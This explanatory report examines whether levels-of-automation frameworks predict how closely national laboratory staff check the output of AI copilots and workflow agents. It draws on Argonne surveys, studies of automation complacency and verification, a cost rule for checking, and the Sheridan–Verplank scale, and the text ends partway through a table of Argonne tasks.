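# Do levels of automation predict how closely national laboratory staff check AI copilots and workflow agents?

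## The two kinds of AI tool and what counts as enough monitoring

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, levels of automation describe how a person and a machine share a task. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the best-known version in 2000. Their scale runs from 1 (the machine does nothing) to 10 (it does everything), and they applied it separately to each of four stages of a task. Most of the early cases came from cockpits and control rooms. Staff at US national laboratories, the large research centres that the government funds and contractors run, now work with a newer kind of automation. They ask language models for code, summaries and drafts, and they have begun to hand over whole tasks.

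No known study has directly measured whether levels of automation predict how closely national laboratory staff check the output of AI copilots and workflow agents. An answer therefore has to draw on surveys, theory, experiments done elsewhere and observation of people at work.

### Why a laboratory cares

In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain, nine months after publishing it. The two authors had asked Microsoft Copilot, a commercial chat assistant, to turn a list of PubMed identifiers (the index numbers of biomedical papers) into formatted references, and they submitted the references without looking any of them up. 李 and 梅 report in *谁的锅？* (2026) that most of the dozen or more references do not appear in any public database. The two authors may have thought it was safe to skip the check because the job was clerical.

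Many other authors have made the same mistake. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations were invented in 2025 alone. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a separate audit of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 by early 2026. Topaz began that work after nearly publishing a fake citation, according to an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that such tools invent things, had checked every citation, but a journal editor queried one that turned out to be fake. The penalties are also growing. In May, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) linked to news that researchers who use hallucinated references face a ban from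 arXiv, where physicists post many of their papers first.

A wrong setting in a data analysis is much harder for a reader to spot than a wrong citation, which can be looked up. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (Wagman, Dearing and Chetty, 2025) includes an interview with a data scientist at Argonne National Laboratory who uses a language model to translate plain-English requests into code for an analysis script with over 20 parameters. A wrong but plausible value in such a script could produce a wrong but plausible image, which would then go into the paper.

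*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025) describes a language-model assistant at a working synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that supplies X-rays to many experiments at once. One incorrect magnet setting there can lose the beam or damage hardware, disrupting dozens of experiments. *Lightfall* (2026) describes a control platform for beamlines, the stations where the X-rays reach a sample, and documents a session on 19 May 2026 in which an agent ran a scan on real equipment from a single typed request. The platform has built-in safeguards rather than relying on the user's vigilance. High-stakes actions wait for the operator to answer a yes/no prompt, called an approval gate, and separate controllers block dangerous commands whether a person or a program issued them. Those controllers stop a motor from hitting its limit, but they don't prevent a safe scan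 from covering the wrong range.

### Copilots and workflow agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It builds an answer by repeating that prediction. Unless someone adds a search or a database lookup, the program doesn't check its answer against any outside source, so an invented reference looks just like a real one.

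Wagman and colleagues sort the uses they heard about at Argonne into two kinds. A *copilot* works alongside the user and responds in conversation, and the user acts on each response. A *workflow agent* carries out a complex task mostly on its own and returns the output.

Suppose a scientist has X-ray measurements of one sample at forty temperatures and wants to plot peak width against temperature. With a copilot, she asks how to subtract the background signal, reads the dozen lines of code it returns, runs them on one file, notices that the curve dips below zero, and asks again. She sees each piece of the copilot's work before the next one starts. With a workflow agent, she names the folder and types a one-sentence request. The agent opens the files, drops three that look damaged, picks a range for the background, fits the peaks, draws the plot and returns it with a paragraph of explanation.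 If the background range is wrong, she has a fair chance of noticing as she works with the copilot, but with the agent she has to check for the error deliberately.

The line between the two is blurry. Both can use the same model, and the definition of an agent includes "semi-autonomous" systems. The data scientist's parameter script counts as an early workflow agent in the Argonne study, although a person still words each request. The interviewees rarely used the word "copilot"; the researchers imposed it to organise what they heard.

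### What monitoring is and how it fails

Human-factors researchers call the agent user's position *supervisory control*. The person sets the goal, the machine does the work, and the person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. The standard example is an operator in a chemical plant. A copilot user is only partly in this position because she still does much of the task.

*Monitoring* is everything a person does to find out whether the machine's work is right. A plant operator does most of this while the process runs, but someone who gives an agent a task may do it only by reading the result afterwards.

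*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In the X-ray task, it would include noticing that three files are missing from the plot, understanding that all three came from the hottest measurements, and expecting the trend to be unreliable at the highest temperatures.

When a machine takes over a task, people tend to lose awareness of what is happening and with it their readiness to step in, which is called the *out-of-the-loop problem*. The MINIMA Consortium's *Evaluation Results* (2018), from a European project on air traffic control, uses the term for the harm that growing automation can do to controllers' performance. One common measure is *return-to-manual performance*, which is how well people do the task by hand after the automation is switched off.

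*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes justify. *Automation bias* is following a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. The two overlap, since someone who never looks at the evidence will often follow bad advice, but a person can also look at the evidence and still side with the machine. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey find that complacency occurs in both experts and novices when several tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not cure it. The desirable alternative is *calibrated trust*, which means trusting an output when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong.

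### The standard that complacency needs

The word "justify" makes the definition of complacency hard to apply, as Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000. Someone with several things to watch cannot watch them all at once, so a sensible operator looks at a reliable machine only now and then. If the machine fails between looks, the operator will miss the failure even with the best possible plan for dividing attention. A missed error therefore does not demonstrate complacency. To demonstrate it, a researcher needs a standard for how much checking the situation warranted and a record showing that the person did less.

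They objected partly on moral grounds. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in a poorly designed system. In Topaz's case, a fake citation got through despite a check of every citation, and it would be odd to call that complacent.

Judging monitoring against such a standard can overturn a diagnosis of complacency. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then compares earlier participants' behaviour with it. People with constantly reliable automation monitored inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would have made them less efficient.

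Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, turned the idea into a number. Their participants, 24 engineering students, ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The readings that could confirm or refute a diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each one vanished again after ten seconds, so the log file recorded exactly who had looked at what. For every diagnosis the researchers specified which readings a person would need. The *verification ratio* is the share of those readings that the participant opened:

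verification ratio = relevant items inspected ÷ relevant items needed

The score runs from 0 (no attempt to verify) to 1 (a complete check). Someone who opens three of the five readings they need gets 0.6, the average that Bahner and colleagues observed.

On their scale, any ratio under 1, including 0.6, counts as some degree of complacency, and Moray and Inagaki might well have objected to that. The students also had to log a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared, and the ratio doesn't account for the time a full check takes away from those duties.

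People can inspect the readings that reveal a machine's error and still miss it. The share of errors they notice is the *detection rate*, which can therefore differ from the share of readings they inspect. When the aid finally gave a false diagnosis, 74 percent of participants followed it, and about a fifth of those had opened every reading that proved it wrong. That is only three or four people, so the proportion means little, but it does show that a full check can fail. Participants who caught the false diagnosis had still checked more on earlier faults, inspecting 89 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 percent for those who missed it.

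Applying the measure to a laboratory's AI tools requires a list of relevant items, and some lists are much easier to write than others. The list for a bibliography is short. It covers whether each paper exists and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The list for the agent's plot would have to include the dropped files, the background range and the quality of each fit, and the person checking would need to understand all of them. The two outputs differ in *checkability*, which is how easily and reliably a given person can tell whether an output is right. Checkability depends on the person as much as on the output.

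### When a check is worth its cost

A simple cost rule supplies the missing price. Let *p* be the chance that an output contains an error, *d* the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss that finding it avoids, and *c* the cost of the check in the same units as *L*. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the user pays *c* for certain and still suffers the errors that slip through, which comes to *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The second sum is the smaller one whenever

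*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If an output has a 5 percent chance of containing an error, a check catches 80 percent of errors, and a missed error takes ten hours to fix, then the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 hours of rework. It is therefore worth doing if it takes less than 24 minutes.

People can usually choose how closely to check, so *d* and *c* move together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a five-minute skim finds 40 percent of the errors and a thirty-minute review finds 80 percent. With ten hours at stake, the skim saves 12 minutes on average and the review saves 24, which is less time than the review takes, so the skim is enough. With a hundred hours at stake, the extra 25 minutes of reviewing save another two hours on average, so the skim is no longer enough.

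The PNAS references fail this test by a wide margin. Looking up fifteen references at a minute each takes a quarter of an hour. Even if the authors had put the chance of an invented reference at only 5 percent, and the cost of a retraction at a mere 40 hours, a check that finds 95 percent of such errors would have been worth nearly two hours. (These numbers are guesses, and kind ones.)

In practice, people act on the *p* and *L* they perceive. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, proposed dropping the word "complacency" for roughly this reason and asking instead how a person perceived the risk and how much of it they would tolerate. The loss may also fall mostly on other people. A wrong magnet setting may mean an awkward afternoon for the person who approved it and a lost day of measurements for the other beamlines, so a check can easily be worthwhile for the laboratory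 even when it isn't worth that person's time.

The rule uses averages, which suit rework better than accelerator damage, and it leaves out the time people waste on false alarms.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. An agent carries out a task in 12 steps, each with an independent 2 percent chance of error. The chance that all 12 steps go right is 0.98^12, or 78.5 percent, so 21.5 percent of runs contain at least one error. A copilot's answer is wrong 5 percent of the time. The table shows flawed outputs that users accept, as a share of all outputs, under two assumptions about which errors users catch.

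| Tool | Outputs with an error | Detection rate | Flawed and accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent, weak final review | 21.5% | 40% | 12.9% |
| Copilot, alert user | 5% | 80% | 1% |
| Agent, strong final review | 21.5% | 90% | 2.2% |
| Copilot, inattentive user | 5% | 20% | 4% |

The agent is much the worse case in the first pair and the copilot is in the second, although only the detection rates have changed. At equal detection rates, the agent is still worse because it makes more errors. If users catch 80 percent of errors with both tools, 4.3 percent of the agent's runs end up flawed and accepted, against 1 percent of the copilot's answers. The copilot becomes worse only when the share of errors its user misses is more than about 4.3 times the share the agent's user misses. With these error rates, then, a framework that ranks the tools by how much they automate ranks the less dangerous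 tool as more dangerous only if people check the copilot far less well than the agent.

The comparison is biased toward the copilot in one respect, because it sets a single copilot answer against a whole agent run. If the scientist needs 12 copilot answers to finish the same task and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and accepted, then 11.4 percent of finished tasks contain a flaw, only slightly below the agent's 12.9 percent. If both tools have the same 2 percent error rate per step and the user is still alert, the copilot's figure drops to 4.7 percent. Anyone who claims that one kind of tool is safer therefore needs to specify whether they are counting answers or finished tasks.

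Audits of published references also measure only what is in the last column. Topaz's 56.9 per 10,000 papers is what remained after any checking by authors, referees and editors. An accurate tool with careless users could leave as many errors as a poor tool with careful users. Experimenters plant errors so that they know how many there were before checking and can tell these two cases apart.

For the agent with the weak review, again with ten hours at stake, the cost rule makes the review worth up to 52 minutes. A scientist who spends forty minutes on it has checked enough by that standard and will still accept about one flawed run in eight. If the laboratory finds that intolerable, telling her to be more careful probably won't help much. She needs a check that finds more in the same forty minutes, for instance with a report from the agent that lists the files it dropped.

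## Surveys and interviews with laboratory staff

The most detailed account of how national laboratory staff use these tools comes from Argonne, a laboratory near Chicago with several thousand employees. In January 2024 its IT group gave everyone access to Argo, a chatbot that ran on a private copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wagman and colleagues studied the first eight months. They received 80 survey responses, kept 66 after removing incomplete and insincere ones, and interviewed 22 of the respondents for half an hour each. About half the respondents worked in science and most of the others in operations, which at Argonne includes IT, finance, safety and a fire department.

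Fewer than one employee in ten used Argo in any month, although the number of monthly users nearly tripled between the second month and the last. Total use of language models was higher because many people used other tools. Among respondents, 82 percent had tried ChatGPT and 67 percent had tried Argo. Only 29 percent agreed that language models had become an essential part of their work. OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4, so the study describes interested people trying out a model that was not among the best even in 2024.

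### Tasks that staff could check

Most copilot use was clerical. Staff used copilots to make emails sound friendlier or more professional, and one scientist had the model write his replies when he was too annoyed to write politely himself. A scientist whose first language is not English used it to get the tone right. An engineer in operations gave it notes from an incident debriefing, and it produced a decent report.

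In these cases the writer already had the content and wanted help with wording or layout, so they could judge the result by reading it carefully. Wagman and colleagues found that staff mostly used the models this way, for structured text they could easily verify. *How generative artificial intelligence is changing work at a national laboratory*, Argonne National Laboratory's press release about the study, also describes employees as mostly sticking to tasks where they can easily check the AI's work.

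Many staff wanted help with reading. One scientist hoped to reduce each paper to bullet points, and another wanted a weekly digest of his field. They hesitated to rely on the models for this because the models invented facts and citations. The surest way to check a summary is to read the paper, which is the work they hoped to avoid. Still, about 60 percent of respondents had at least tried using the models to summarise literature.

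Some staff also used AI on text that was harder to check. After a safety incident, one operations team collected 313 survey responses and used Argo to help identify the themes. A reader can tell whether a proposed theme makes sense, but has to go back to the responses to find out whether the model missed one.

### The first workflow agents

Twenty-seven percent of respondents mentioned workflow automation in their written answers, though many were still only hoping to have it. The working examples were built in-house and narrow in scope.

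One science team used lensless imaging, in which a detector records how light or X-rays scatter from a sample and an algorithm reconstructs an image from the scattering pattern. The reconstruction takes a lot of computing and an expert to tune the settings. A manager on the team had begun experimenting with a language model to let scientists ask for a sharper image, but the approach didn't fully work yet.

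The data scientist who used a language model to set the parameters of his analysis script worked on the same team. He had written the script himself but still forgot what some of the variables were called. He also gave the model text files that summarised his experience with different techniques, and added to them as he processed new data. He and one colleague were the main users, but he thought the tool would be more useful to beginners. He would probably notice an odd parameter value, but a beginner might not know it was odd.

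A safety expert had automated his group's morning instrument checks. The existing software took 1960s-style scripted inputs. In his new application, he picked a chemical element, set some parameters and clicked "run", and a language model generated a Python script that controlled the old programs. He had no formal training in software engineering and had built the application in a couple of days, also with a model's help. He may well know what a normal instrument check looks like, and if so he could spot a wild result. An error in the code that produced a normal-looking result would be worse in a safety check and much harder for him to find.

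Staff also described an "AI scientist", an agent that would propose hypotheses, test them in simulations and revise them with little human help. At the time, this agent was an ambition of the laboratory rather than a tool staff used.

The copilot and agent tasks at Argonne therefore differed in how hard they were to check as well as in how much the machine did. Checking an email takes a minute and no special knowledge, while checking a reconstructed image may take an expert. If someone had measured how many errors staff caught across all these tasks, they would probably have found that staff caught a larger share with the copilot. That wouldn't show that the level of automation was the cause, because staff had mostly given the copilot work that was easy to check. A fair comparison would give the same task to both kinds of tool.

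Choosing which tasks to give a model is also a precaution. A scientist who refuses to let a model summarise papers has dealt with the risk before there is any output to verify. The verification ratio doesn't count that decision, so a cautious laboratory and a careless one could have similar ratios.

### What worried them, and what nobody measured

The most common worry was reliability, which 44 percent of respondents mentioned. Twenty-one percent mentioned overreliance. These percentages count only people who brought up the worry themselves, in written answers to general questions about problems, ethics and security. More might have agreed if the researchers had asked about each worry directly.

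People who felt they understood the technology worried about others relying on it too much, but not about doing so themselves. One had seen "very smart researchers" use a chatbot as a search engine to verify information. They may have been right about their colleagues, but if most people think overreliance happens to somebody else, they are likely to overstate how closely they check the technology's output themselves.

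Wagman and colleagues' questionnaire covered familiarity with language models, frequency of use, 15 kinds of task, and concerns, but they did not measure checking or error detection. The closest they came was asking interviewees what goes wrong when a model fails at a task, and people can only describe failures they noticed. They also did not use levels of automation. Most of the sample were early adopters, and people with little interest in the technology may check differently.

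Nobody can go back and count the errors in the Argo answers that staff accepted in 2024, because the logs contained user names, times, settings and the length of each query and response, but none of the text. Some staff valued this for privacy, and it makes sense at a laboratory that handles sensitive data.

### Argonne since 2024

The tools improved quickly. In November 2024, Argonne researchers tried o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model, on their own scientific problems in a session that produced 180 recorded conversations. *EAIRA* (2025) reports that half of the researchers rated the model's solutions as strong or exceptional, and 51 percent compared such models to PhD students or postdocs. These ratings show how good the solutions seemed to the researchers, who could have rated a flawed solution highly if they missed an error.

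In August 2025 the software vendor Ask Sage announced that Argonne National Laboratory had adopted its platform, which offers more than 25 models and role-specific agents. By October, Argonne's Argo service had grown from a chat window into one that staff could build into their own programs, and its use was rising in both science and operations, according to a seminar notice (Argonne National Laboratory, 2025). The notice lists balancing agents' autonomy with compliance among the remaining challenges. A May 2026 Business Wire release describes another Argonne service, which supplies models to the laboratory's own researchers and to users at other Department of Energy laboratories. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), staff at Argonne's X-ray source have since described running agents in routine operation.

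Almost 1,600 Argonne employees have attended training on generative AI, according to the laboratory's press release. Attendance and usage figures are easy to collect, but they don't measure whether staff check the AI's answers.

Habits may have changed most in reading. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) cites OpenAI's figures for June and July 2026, in which reading and knowledge acquisition made up more than 35 percent of ChatGPT requests for scientific research, and writing and communication more than 30 percent. These figures cover scientists in general, and a share of requests is not comparable with the share of Argonne staff who had ever tried a task. Even so, reading was the largest category, although Argonne's staff had wanted to use AI for it in 2024 but distrusted the results. Scientists may trust AI more because the models have improved, or they may simply have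 become used to it. If laboratory staff have made the same shift, they now use copilots for work that is harder to check, and the 2024 finding may no longer hold.

### Confidence and critical thinking

A survey of office workers gives some idea of how growing trust in AI might affect its users. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) recruited 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. Each described three recent uses, and 936 of these examples were usable. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically and rated their confidence in the AI, in their own ability to do the task without it, and in their ability to evaluate its output. They reported critical thinking in 59 percent of the examples.

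People who were more confident in the AI reported critical thinking less often. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale halved the odds of reporting it, so an even chance would fall to one in three. People who were more confident in their own ability reported critical thinking more often. One more point of that confidence would raise an even chance to about 57 percent, and an extra point of confidence in evaluating the output had a similar effect. Neither the type of task nor a person's general trust in generative AI made a clear difference.

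These data can't establish that trust makes people complacent. Someone who trusts a chatbot to fix spelling, and doesn't look hard at the result, may be making a sensible choice. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the outputs were right, so they could not separate justified confidence from misplaced confidence. They also say that their analysis does not establish cause.

"Critical thinking" was also broader than checking, since it included setting a goal and rewording a prompt as well as judging the answer. In their written explanations, 125 of the 319 participants described testing output against objective criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources or their own expertise. Only 23 described looking up the references the AI gave.

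The reasons people gave for not thinking critically fit the cost rule (check when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*) fairly well. Fifty-five participants called a task trivial, which means a small loss *L*. Eighty-three trusted or relied on the AI, often because they thought the chance of error *p* was low. Forty-four were short of time, which raises the cost *c*. Another reason, given by 58, was trouble inspecting the answer, often because they didn't know the subject, which lowers the chance *d* that a check finds an error. One salesperson with a daily quota used AI to save time and had little time left to think about the result. A scientist with three hours left on an X-ray instrument might skip checks for the same reason.

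### How scientists say they check code

More direct evidence comes from a survey of people who write code for research. In July and August 2025, a team led by Gabrielle O'Brien of the University of Michigan asked them to describe one recent task they had done with an AI tool and how they decided the output was acceptable. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 506 of the 527 accounts. Ninety-four percent came from people in higher education and only 12 came from national laboratories, too few to show anything specific to laboratories. ChatGPT was the main tool for 62 percent of respondents, and most were not using agents.

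Fifty-three percent of respondents described running the code, 23 percent inspecting its output, 19 percent reading the code, and 16 percent looking at a plot. Three percent mentioned automated tests, and 2 percent review by another person. In nearly every account, the person who asked for the code was the only person who checked it.

How much checking staff did depended on the task. The table shows, for four common tasks, the share of accounts that mentioned running the code as the only check and the share that mentioned more than one kind of check.

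| Task | Accounts | Only ran the code | More than one check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debugging | 88 | 35% | 38% |
| Data handling | 121 | 21% | about half |
| Statistical analysis | 55 | 13% | 51% |
| Mathematical and scientific computing | 59 | 12% | 58% |

When a run no longer produces the error message after debugging, something has changed, but the fix may also have altered the science. A data-handling script can finish without an error and still have dropped a tenth of the rows. Respondents who were making plots mostly checked them by looking, and one called the result "literally visually validated". Looking at a plot is a fair way to check the colour of the bars but a poor way to check the data behind them.

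O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking whether a check brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the person and the AI. A hand calculation, an older program or a colleague provides such evidence, while running the code or asking the model to explain itself does not. The common checks were weak by that standard, although a weak check may be enough for a throwaway plot.

The most important finding for surveys is that people who were surer of their ability to evaluate the output did not report more checks or noticeably different ones. The correlation between this confidence and the number of checks was 0.05, and a sample of about 460 people would probably have revealed a correlation of even 0.15. Confidence in the tool (0.33) and confidence in doing the task alone (0.30) were much better predictors.

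This seems to conflict with the survey of office workers, where people who were confident in their evaluation reported critical thinking more often. The difference may arise because Lee and colleagues asked people whether they had thought critically, and confident people may be more likely to say yes, whereas O'Brien and colleagues counted the actions that people described. Brief written accounts are a crude measure, though, so that count could have missed a real link. Either way, a laboratory will learn little about what its staff check by asking how confident they are in their checking.

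Experience made no clear difference to the checks people reported, but people with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves, while those with more experience tended to do the reverse. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same survey, covered all 868 respondents, 21 of them at national laboratories. Among those who used AI tools, people who accepted more lines of generated code at a time felt more productive. Some of them may have revised the code heavily afterwards, but accepting two hundred lines at once is already closer to using an agent, where the user judges one large output at the end.

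### Why self-reports cannot give a detection rate

In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026), software engineering researchers urge one another to double-check AI results by hand and against outside sources. Because researchers know they should check, their answers about checking are hard to interpret. They may report what they should have done rather than what they did.

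The figures are just as likely to understate checking as to overstate it. When O'Brien and colleagues sorted respondents' accounts, they counted only what people had explicitly written. If someone mentioned looking at a plot but not running the code that drew it, they did not count that person as having run the code, although somebody must have. The share of people who ran the code is therefore higher than the reported 53 percent, while some of the other figures may be too high because respondents wanted to seem diligent. Nobody knows the size of either error.

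Surveys and interviews can't establish a detection rate, even if staff are honest and remember everything. People can report the errors they noticed, but the rate also depends on the ones they missed and so don't know about. A scientist who reports no errors all month may have an excellent tool or may never have checked its output.

This can reverse a comparison between tools. In an invented example, a copilot and an agent each make 20 errors in a month, and a scientist catches 16 of the copilot's and 8 of the agent's. If asked which tool makes more mistakes, she will name the copilot, and she may well start to check the agent less. A survey of a hundred scientists like her would make the agent look twice as accurate because its errors are harder to see.

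A laboratory could estimate the missing number by having two people check the same output separately and list the errors they find. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the first person caught 6 of the 10 errors the second person found, which suggests a detection rate of around 60 percent. The estimate will be too high if some errors are hard for everyone to spot, because both people will miss them. Such pairs of records are probably scarce, because only 2 percent of the accounts O'Brien and colleagues analysed mentioned a second person.

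## The levels-of-automation framework and what it predicts

Staff cannot report the errors they missed, so a laboratory can only find out where checking fails by measuring or predicting it. The levels-of-automation framework is the obvious source of predictions, but engineers developed it for machines that move things. Its levels and stages need some adapting to fit systems that mostly produce text and code.

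### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced the ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their robot arms. At the time, a student in the same MIT laboratory was building an arm that could learn to take a nut off a bolt, in effect a small workflow agent without a language model. The operator recorded the steps once: grip the nut, turn it half a revolution, pull. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on, so the arm went back and turned it again. Otherwise, it put the nut in a box. After the recording, one button ran the routine, and the operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

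The table paraphrases the version of the scale in the US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998). The last column applies each level to the choice of a background range in the earlier X-ray example.

| Level | What the machine does | Choosing the background range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | The scientist picks the range herself |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists every workable range |
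| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows her three ranges |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends one range, and she types it in |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It applies the range once she clicks "yes" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It applies the range after 30 seconds unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It applies the range and states it in the report |
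| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It applies the range and states it if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It applies the range and mentions it only if a rule in the program marks it as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | It applies the range and gives no account of it |

Up to level 6, each step on the scale takes away some of the person's part in the decision. From level 7, the machine always acts without her, and it reports less to her afterwards as the level rises. These upper levels may matter more for someone who checks the work at the end. At level 7 she can compare the stated range with the data, but at level 10 she would have to work the range out from the finished plot, if she could do it at all.

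A single run can also involve several levels. If an agent states the background range in its report but mentions the three dropped files only when the scientist asks, it is at level 7 for choosing the range and level 8 for dropping the files.

The National Research Council warned that the levels are qualitative and "not intended to be dimensional, ordinal representations". Researchers therefore should not average them or assume that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 5 to 6. Taken literally, the warning also rules out using the numbers to rank systems, which later researchers did.

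### The four stages

The ten levels describe a decision and what follows from it. They suit a machine that only gathers or interprets information less well, so the National Research Council added a separate scale for information. It also treated carrying out an action as a third matter, with just two settings, manual and automatic. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, then divided the work into four stages and let each one range from fully manual to fully automatic:

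1. Information acquisition: finding, sensing and filtering data.
2. Information analysis: combining the data into an assessment of what is going on.
3. Decision and action selection: choosing what to do about it.
4. Action implementation, or execution: doing it.

Software at a beamline might collect the detector readings, work out that the sample is drifting out of the X-rays, choose to move the stage by a tenth of a millimetre and send the command to the motor. Each of these steps can have its own level of automation. For example, the software could diagnose the drift on its own but leave the choice of move to the scientist.

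The 1998 scale for information rates a system on six features. A system is more automated if it filters data, sends each user what is relevant to them, transforms raw data into something more useful, attaches estimates of its own confidence, compares sources, and understands requests in ordinary language instead of requiring exact commands. A chatbot handles ordinary language very well, but a plain language model with no search or database doesn't compare sources.

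Two of the six features, confidence estimates and comparisons between sources, raise the level of automation but also help the reader check, which complicates the idea that more automation means less checking. If a model marked the less reliable sentences in its summary of a paper, the summary would count as more automated than one without marks, but a reader would probably check more of those sentences against the paper.

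### A design guide or a theory

Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model mainly as a design guide, to make choosing what to automate, and how far, less subjective. A designer proposes a level of automation for each stage and first judges it by the primary criteria, which are its effects on the person's workload (how much mental effort the job takes), situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The designer then considers secondary criteria, including the machine's reliability and how serious a bad outcome would be, and revises the proposal if it does badly on either set.

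The earlier rule (check when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*) shows why the order of the criteria matters. Reliability determines *p*, the chance of an error, and the cost of outcomes is *L*. The primary criteria mostly affect *d*, the chance that a person who checks will find the error. A designer who started with reliability might see that a system is right 98 percent of the time and give little thought to what its user will notice in the other 2 percent.

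The framework also comes with a recommendation from the National Research Council to use lower levels of decision automation for tasks with more uncertain consequences. Its example of a safe decision to automate is handing an aircraft over to the next controller, which has predictable results. An instruction to the aircraft is riskier, because the pilot may be unable to follow it or may follow it wrongly. At a synchrotron, the same advice would allow a program to name data files by itself but not to change a magnet setting. But the advice depends on somebody judging the risk correctly beforehand, which can be difficult. Formatting a list of references looks about as safe as naming files, yet two authors lost their PNAS commentary because of it.

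The FAA, the US aviation regulator, used the levels as guidance. Its 2003 design standard included a table of them and cited the 2000 paper in support of involving users in design. Sheridan, however, had remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he and others expected.

Still, a designer can't apply the primary criteria without predicting how a given level will affect people, and such predictions have gradually become part of the framework. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, presents the framework as a taxonomy, a model and a set of theories. The central theory is a trade-off in which more automation improves results while the machine works but makes them worse when it fails. Researchers disagree about whether this holds outside simple experiments, and Jamieson and Skraaning share the worry that the models poorly predict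 how operators of complex systems behave.

If the framework fails to predict how closely staff check chatbots, the 2000 paper would still be valid as a design guide, but a laboratory shouldn't use the framework to decide where it can rely on staff to catch errors.

### Degree of automation

With four stages and a level for each, every system has a profile of four numbers, and profiles are awkward to compare. Researchers who wanted to put very different systems in order combined stage and level into the *degree of automation*. They needed three postulates, all of which assume that everything else is equal:

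1. A higher level is more automation.
2. A later stage is more automation.
3. Higher levels combined with a greater number of automated stages are more automation.

For tools that automate a single stage, the ranking takes one line. Let *s* be the stage, from 1 to 4, and *l* the level, from 1 to 10. Tool B has a higher degree of automation than tool A whenever

*s*(B) ≥ *s*(A) and *l*(B) ≥ *l*(A), with at least one of the two strictly greater.

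A tool at analysis level 3 therefore ranks below one at analysis level 8, which ranks below one at selection level 8. A tool at selection level 3 ranks above the tool at analysis level 3 and below the one at selection level 8. But it can't be ranked against the tool at analysis level 8, because it works at a later stage and a lower level. The ranking is therefore a partial order, meaning that some pairs can't be ranked.

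Ranking the remaining pairs would require knowing how many levels equal one stage, for example whether moving one stage later counts as much as a change of three levels. Nobody has measured this, and it can't be estimated from the experiments that researchers later pooled to test the trade-off, because none of them compared such a pair.

### Where the Argonne tasks fall

The next table applies the framework to nine tasks that Wagman and colleagues heard about at Argonne. Two of them have not been described yet in this report. Many staff wanted to ask a model about laboratory rules, from holiday policy to safety standards. A manager in charge of a multi-year upgrade wanted an agent to read the slides from daily safety talks, draw a Gantt chart (a timeline of who did what and when) and show which jobs had taken longer than planned. Where a tool automates several stages, the table gives the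 one that matters most for the user's decision.

| Task | Kind of tool | Main stage | Level | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up laboratory rules (hoped for) | Copilot | Acquisition | 7 | The model picks the passages and shows them to the reader |
| Finding themes in 313 survey responses | Copilot | Analysis | 4 | The model suggests themes, and the team decides whether to use them |
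| Condensing papers to bullet points (hoped for) | Copilot | Analysis | 8 | The reader learns what the model left out only by asking or by reading the paper |
| Polishing an email | Copilot | Selection | 4 | The model suggests one wording, and the writer edits and sends it |
| Sharpening a lensless X-ray image (experimental) | Agent | Analysis | 7 | The model adjusts the settings and returns the image |
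| Building a Gantt chart from safety talks (hoped for) | Agent | Analysis | 8 | The manager would have to ask, or reread the slides, to find a missing job |
| Setting over 20 parameters in an analysis script | Agent | Selection | 7 | The generated code goes straight to the computer, and the user can presumably read it afterwards |
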